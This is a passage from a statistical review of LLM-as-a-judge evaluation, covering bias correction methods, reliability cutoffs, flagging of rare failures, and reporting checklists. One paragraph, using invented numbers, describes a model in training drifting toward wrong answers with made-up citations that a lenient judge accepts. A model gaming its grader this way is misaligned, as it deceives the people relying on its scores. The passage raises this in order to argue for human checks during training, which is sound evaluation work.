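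In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction formula for any imperfect judge, and that for yes-or-no codes PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any such method can be. They compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a random 10% of the votes for correction. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the formula and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++.

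However, 10% was only 41 to 49 votes per comparison. By a rough calculation, those votes alone would have given intervals 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges' codes probably added nothing useful. The judges were poor at this task, with *J* between 0.14 and 0.46.

PPI++ is guaranteed to do no worse than human codes alone only in large samples, because in small ones the estimate of λ is unreliable. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate that, for normally distributed scores and unlimited judge codes, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of human codes. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 codes and 0.06 for 300. The threshold is different for yes-or-no codes, but this is unlikely to matter with 300 codes because the correlations for models A and B are high, at 0.79 and 0.64.

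Mani and colleagues also found that intervals tend to be too narrow when the same human codes are used both to choose λ and to calculate the estimate. To correct this, they split the codes in half, choose λ on one half, calculate the estimate on the other, then swap the halves and average the results.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate at its task than the tested model is, correction can't reduce the number of human codes needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This limit is serious for a judge that has to work out the right answer itself. It should matter less for SimpleQA or abstention, because comparing a reply with a reference answer, or recognising "I don't know", is usually easier than answering the question.

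### Design-based supervised learning

Plain prediction-powered inference assumes that every reply had the same chance of being coded by people. Researchers who study abstention often need unequal chances, because a simple random sample contains too few abstentions. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for social scientists who use language models to code texts. The method allows unequal chances, provided the researcher knows them and none is zero.

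A statistical model first predicts how a person would code each reply, using the judge's code and other features such as length. It is trained on human codes from other parts of the data, so it never predicts a reply that it learned from. Each reply that people coded then gets an adjusted value:

prediction + (human code − prediction) / chance of being sampled

Each of the other replies has its prediction as its value, and the average of all the values is the estimated rate. Suppose that people code one in ten of the replies that the judge didn't count as abstentions, and that the model gives one of these a 5% chance of being an abstention. If a person finds that it is one, its value is 0.05 + 0.95/0.1, or 9.55, because it stands in for similar replies that nobody checked. If the person finds that it isn't, its value is −0.45. A poor prediction doesn't bias the average, but it makes the estimate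 noisier. A few missed abstentions with values near 10 can also move the estimate a lot.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 text-coding tasks with 100 human codes each. The language model was 78% accurate at detecting misinformation, yet its raw estimates of misinformation's prevalence were off by 9 points, and their 95% intervals contained the true figure only 0.6% of the time. The correction removed the bias and reduced the typical error to 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human codes alone. For toxicity, where the model was only 57% accurate, the typical error was 4.9 points with the correction and 5.0 with human codes alone. The gain over human codes alone is therefore modest unless the judge is fairly accurate.

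Design-based supervised learning can also estimate relationships, such as whether a model abstains less often in longer replies. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared it with prediction-powered inference on four datasets, using each to estimate how several features of a text related to a yes-or-no code. Both did better on average than the expert codes alone. Design-based supervised learning usually had the smaller error, but on one dataset about misinformation it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and the expert codes alone, and the researchers couldn't find out why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert codes. A single abstention rate is easier to estimate and probably needs fewer, as Egami and colleagues' results with 100 codes suggest.

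For a simple random sample, PPI++ is the easier choice. Design-based supervised learning is better suited to a sample with extra abstentions, as long as the researcher recorded how the sample was drawn. Neither standard method fits a sample that grows by following up interesting cases. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most research on these methods assumes a sampling plan fixed in advance, but also cites extensions in which earlier results guide what people code next.

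### Errors that no correction can repair

All these methods estimate the score that the human coders would have given the full run, so if the codebook measures the wrong thing, the corrected score will too. For example, if a single "declined" code covers both admissions of ignorance and safety refusals, correcting its rate won't separate them.

A correction can also make a score measure the wrong thing. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests a method that removes a judge's apparent preference for longer texts. This helps when length has nothing to do with quality. But in one set of machine-written summaries, people also gave longer summaries higher scores (a correlation of 0.79). Removing the effect of length there lowered success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

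Wrong human codes do similar damage, because every method here treats them as the truth. If 12% of a model's claims are false but the human coders miss a quarter of those, a perfect judge would report 12% and the correction would lower this to 9%. The first readers of the medical replies in Cecil and Freedman's study missed many errors that the judge had found, so a correction based on their codes would have made the judge's score less accurate. Collecting more codes from the same people would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong figure.

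## Deciding whether the judge is good enough, and reporting it

A judge can be accurate enough to show that one model is far better than another but still too inaccurate for publishing either model's score. Researchers therefore need to know how they will use the grades before deciding whether the judge is good enough. Many instead compare an agreement coefficient with a customary cutoff.

### Where the cutoffs come from

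The usual minimums for alpha, 0.800 and 0.667, come from Krippendorff. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes him as writing in 2004 that 0.800 is customary and 0.667 is "the lowest conceivable limit" for tentative conclusions. These are conventions, and Krippendorff says the right minimum depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. A study that could affect people's safety needs a higher minimum than an exploratory study.

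A higher minimum also takes more coding to test. According to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, two coders using four equally common codes need 139 codings to test for a minimum of 0.800 at the 5% level and 81 to test for 0.667. For a code that applies to only 5% of replies, the same formula gives about 560 and 330 codings.

Lombard and colleagues based their criteria on Neuendorf's review of several methodologists' rules of thumb. They consider 0.90 nearly always acceptable, 0.80 acceptable in most situations and 0.70 sometimes acceptable in exploratory studies, and they set higher minimums for raw agreement than for coefficients that correct for chance. In their own survey, they counted a variable as reliable if alpha reached 0.70 or, failing that, raw agreement reached 0.90.

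The second half of that rule is too lenient when a category is rare. One of their variables passed with 97% raw agreement and an alpha of −0.006. The invented judge that never recognised an abstention would also pass, with 92.5%. Krippendorff criticised their guidelines in *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004). Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken replied in *A Call for Standardization in Content Analysis Reliability* (2004) that they had expected some features to be rare and had concluded only that those features were rare. That conclusion is probably safe, although the same codes would be useless for identifying which articles had the feature. They also conceded that researchers need better guidance for such data.

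Verbal labels are even looser. Landis and Koch, who proposed them in 1977, called a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", and admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) uses these labels to describe how well a second model agreed with the researchers on the causes of 148 judge errors. On whether an error was of the most common type, kappa was 0.471, or "moderate". But its interval ran from 0.333 to 0.606, which covers the whole "moderate" band and part of "fair", and is entirely below 0.667.

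Even a precisely estimated agreement coefficient is a poor guide to a judge's error rates. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), which tested an older generation of models, judges' agreement with people accounted for only 31% of the variation in their recall and 21% in their precision.

### Three standards and four uses

The advantage of a fixed cutoff is that researchers can set it before they see the results and can't easily argue with it afterwards. The main alternative is parity with human coders, which researchers can check with equivalence tests and similar methods. Parity is more realistic for categories on which careful people disagree, and it makes sense if researchers would otherwise hire another person. A third standard is whether the decision based on the grades would stay the same if the judge's errors were as bad as the evidence allows. This comes closest to Krippendorff's advice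 about the consequences of wrong conclusions, but it takes more work because researchers have to repeat the check for every decision.

Ranking models is the most forgiving use, provided the judge treats the models alike. If two models are equally accurate, judge error can create a false gap between them of up to

θ*d*₁ + (1 − θ)*d*₀

where θ is the share of correct replies, and *d*₁ and *d*₀ are the largest plausible differences between the models in strict and lenient error rates. Suppose that θ is 60% and that these differences are 5 and 2 percentage points. The false gap could then be 3.8 points, so a reported lead of 10 points survives and a lead of 3 does not (before allowing for sampling error). Neither a cutoff nor a parity test reveals this if researchers pool the replies of all the models.

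Pooling can hide other kinds of weak spots. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, had judges pick the better of two replies or declare a tie. To pass, a judge had to show almost no preference between identical replies, and the lower bound on its success rate with different replies had to reach 75%. One judge passed on 485 new items, but under strict instructions it picked the right reply on only 58 of the 154 items that tested precise instruction-following. If two models differed mainly in that skill, the overall pass would be no reason to trust the judge's ranking of them. Another judge failed because its lower bound was 74.5%. Usami and colleagues call their cutoffs working rules, and a miss that small shouldn't carry much weight in deciding whether a judge is good enough.

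Publishing an absolute rate, such as the share of questions on which a model abstains, requires a judge whose errors are either small or measured well enough to correct. An alpha cutoff tests neither. Take an invented judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity:

| True abstention rate | Rate the judge reports | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 0.88 |
| 5% | 6.4% | 0.78 |

The judge passes the 0.800 cutoff when its reported rate is off by 4 points, which is 8% of the true rate, but fails when it is off by 1.4 points, which is 28% of the true rate. Researchers therefore have to decide whether absolute or relative error matters for their claim. Parity with a person doesn't help either, because a person with the same error rates would report the same wrong figures. The useful test is whether the corrected rate, with its interval, still supports the claim.

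Rewarding a model in training is the most demanding use of a judge, because training pushes the model towards whatever the judge accepts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge accepts 90% of wrong answers that cite a made-up source and 3% of other wrong answers. If 2% of wrong answers cite a made-up source before training, the judge accepts 4.7% of wrong answers overall and looks reliable. If training raises the share citing a made-up source to half, the judge accepts 46.5%. A check on 100 wrong answers before training would have included only about two that cited a made-up source.

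A good coefficient or a passed parity test before training is therefore only a starting point, because both describe replies that the model may soon stop writing. People also need to code fresh replies during training and again at the end. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of reporting questions for judges, mentions a study that did the last part, having people assess a model after it was trained on another model's feedback.

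### Flagging rare failures

When failures are rare, even a small false-alarm rate means most flags are wrong. If one reply in 1,000 contains a serious failure, and a judge catches every failure but also flags 1% of good replies, only about one flag in 11 is right.

Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, using the example of MagicSchool, a company that makes AI products for schools. Its judges flag possible failures, such as false claims or unsafe advice, for analysts to read. A second model re-examined about 140,000 flags from a six-month period and did not confirm 94% of them.

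The team made three changes. Most of the judges now grade a suspect reply several times and flag it only if it fails every time. The team also chose a model separately for each type of failure, and rewrote many of the rubrics so that only clear, serious failures count. These are the results on 2,482 synthetic test cases, added up over 21 judges:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
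| Confirmed failures | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags confirmed | 0.6% | 48.9% |

In the first audit, the team dismissed some of the old flags by fixed rules, while in the second, people checked all 88 new flags by hand. This difference could partly explain why the number of confirmed failures rose, although the team had also made some rubrics stricter about particular failures. Even if the first audit missed as many real failures as it confirmed, only 1.2% of the old flags would have been right, so the judge clearly improved on these cases. Because the team used these same cases to choose its changes, the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

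The average also hides a large difference between types of failure. Of the 43 confirmed failures, 30 were malformed or cut-off text. Among the other 58 flags, people confirmed only 13, or 22%.

The new judges caught all 570 severe failures that the team had written to test them, but nobody measured how many moderate ones they miss. Requiring unanimity across runs makes such misses more likely. If a single run catches a moderate failure 90% of the time and the runs are independent, five runs all catch it only 59% of the time. The judge for factual accuracy, the closest to honesty, uses a single run, but its flags still fell from about 48 to one. The test on severe cases can't show whether nearly all the lost flags were false alarms.

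A judge that is wrong half the time can be good enough for analysts who have time to read 88 flags but not 4,002. It would be a bad basis for publishing a failure rate. Rohlfs and colleagues also say that the unanimity rule would be wrong for a system that must block harmful replies immediately.

### Two objections to borrowing the standards

Content analysts want reliability to depend on the codebook rather than on the particular people who applied it. Krippendorff therefore requires, among other conditions, that coders be "freely replaceable". Models are not, as Haman's comparison of 59 of them showed. Usami and colleagues go further and treat any change to the model version, template, rubric, output settings, parser or serving software as a new judge. It is hard to say what wider group of coders one such judge could represent.

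The best reply is that a judge can also be treated as a measuring instrument. Krippendorff presents alpha as a measure of agreement among "observers, coders, judges, raters, annotators or measuring instruments", applicable wherever two or more methods produce data about the same objects. A thermometer doesn't need to be interchangeable with every other thermometer, but someone has to check it. On this view, agreement between a judge and people is meaningful, but the result applies only to the judge tested.

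Part of the objection still holds. If a codebook works with only one model, other researchers can't reproduce the scores once the provider withdraws that model. Krippendorff also wants coders to represent the people whose actions depend on the data, and agreement between models can't show that the models represent those people. At least two people should therefore still code the reference set.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, raises a different problem, with statistics calculated from the judge's grades alone. Zhu constructed short science answers, so that the correct verdicts were known, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge them against checklists of ten claims. Of the judge's 210 outputs, 180 were usable. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a coefficient that is high when answers that satisfy one item on a checklist tend to satisfy the others.

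The judge got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong and had a KR-20 of 0.522. The correct verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.523, so a perfect judge would have seemed no more reliable. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. With one judge and one prompt, no statistic can separate the judge's errors from the properties of the answers. Zhu found a paper that confused the two, taking a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model couldn't serve as a judge, even though that figure also depends on how much the samples vary.

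This is a strong argument against using KR-20 and similar statistics to measure a judge, but it applies only partly to the tests that content analysts use. Those tests compare different coders on the same texts, so they supply the variation that KR-20 lacks. However, alpha between a judge and people does depend on the material, like KR-20, as the rare abstentions showed.

Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts a claim and how often it wrongly rejects one. In his test, the judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of the claims that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a researcher can see which items to rewrite.

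### An example of thorough reporting

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether models follow a scoring rule stated in the prompt, such as an instruction to abstain if the probability of being correct is below 75%. The main test used 12 versions of four small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 points. The models seemed to respond to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold.

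A Qwen3 30B model graded the replies with a version of SimpleQA's prompt. Moon had a second model, gpt-oss-20b, grade a stratified sample of 3,000 replies, plus the audit replies that weren't in that sample. The two models agreed on 97.5% of abstention codes. When both coded a reply as an attempt, they agreed on its correctness 98.2% of the time. A simple program also graded the replies, counting an abstention only if the first sentence contained a phrase such as "not sure".

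Moon then labelled 300 replies without seeing the grades or which model had written each reply. Of these, 240 were a random sample from one type of prompt, and 60 were replies on which the main grader and the program had disagreed. The table shows each grader's agreement with the final labels, with kappa in brackets:

| Grader | 240 random replies | 60 disputed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 97.1% (0.95) | 86.7% (0.79) |
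| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% (0.93) | 83.3% (0.75) |
| Program | 83.8% (0.74) | 10.0% (−0.23) |

Keeping the two samples separate provides two results that a pooled figure would have obscured. The random replies give the usual error rate for that prompt, and the disputed replies show how the graders handle difficult cases.

The study also retested its hypotheses with the program's grades. Of the 14 hypotheses fixed in advance, 12 gave the same result, although two of those 12 didn't depend on the grader. The two that changed compared the models' decisions with their own estimates of what they knew. The models' decisions to answer were weakly consistent with their stated confidence when the main grader's grades were used, but not with the program's. Only the program's grades supported the hypothesis that the models withheld more correct answers than they would have if they had followed their own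 predictions of whether they knew the answer.

The program did badly in the audit, so its results don't refute the main grader's. But they show which conclusions depend on how a grader codes abstentions that models don't state at the start, so Moon treats those conclusions as fragile. A rerun with gpt-oss-20b's grades on every reply would have been more informative, because that model did almost as well as the main grader.

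The human check is the weakest part. The second blind rater was a Claude model, so the only person who coded the replies was the researcher who designed the study. The random sample left out replies to prompts with the "I abstain" line, which produced the main result. This probably matters little, because such replies should be easy to code. The sample also included only 20 replies from each of the 12 versions, too few to compare the grader's error rates between them. The evidence that Moon fixed the hypotheses in advance comes mostly from his own records. An outside timestamp shows that the plan existed before grading began, but not when the earlier steps took place.

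### Published checklists

*LLJ Cards* contains 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the evaluation criteria, the trial phase, the final judge, and the judge's evaluation. It is good at exposing choices that papers usually leave out, with questions about which models and prompts the researchers tried, when they stopped adjusting the judge, and what harm wrong results could do.

Chehbouni and colleagues say that what counts as good enough depends on the task and the goal. They accept that moderate agreement may be enough if it suits the intended use or matches the state of the art. The intended use is a good reason to accept moderate agreement, but matching the state of the art is a poor one, because the best available judge may still be too inaccurate for the decision that depends on it.

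The older checklist by Lombard and colleagues covers the human coding in more detail, and Zhu's four reporting lines deal mainly with the judge's errors and the material:

| Information | Lombard and colleagues | Chehbouni and colleagues | Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who coded the reference set, and how they settled disagreements | Yes | Not directly | No |
| How the researchers drew the sample | Yes | Yes | Partly |
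| Judge's version, prompt and settings | No | Yes | No |
| Rejected prompts and models | No | Yes | No |
| Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, separately | No | Not directly | Yes |
| Harm from wrong results | No | Yes | No |

*LLJ Cards* does not require researchers to report how well the human coders agreed with one another, and the older list does not require them to report which version of the judge produced the scores.

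### What to report

The following list is a synthesis of the evidence in this and the preceding sections, not a published standard. For an honesty score that depends on a judge, a report should give:

1. The decision or claim that the score will support, and the largest error it can tolerate, both fixed before the check.
2. The codebook and the complete judge: model version, prompt, settings, dates and script, including how the script treats unusable outputs.
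3. How the researchers chose the reference set, and the share of each code in it and in the full run.
4. Who coded the reference set, whether they had written the codebook, and how well they agreed before any discussion.
5. A table of the judge's codes against the human codes for each model, with intervals for the error rates.
6. Any agreement coefficient chosen in advance, with separate results for random and disputed replies.
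7. The raw score, and the corrected score with its interval.
8. Which conclusions change under a second grader that has also passed a human check.
9. The date of the last check on the anchor set, and whether the replies are available for regrading.

If there is room for only one of these items, it should be the table in item 5. Readers who also know the sampling method from item 3 can use the table to calculate the error rates, the usual coefficients and a corrected score.
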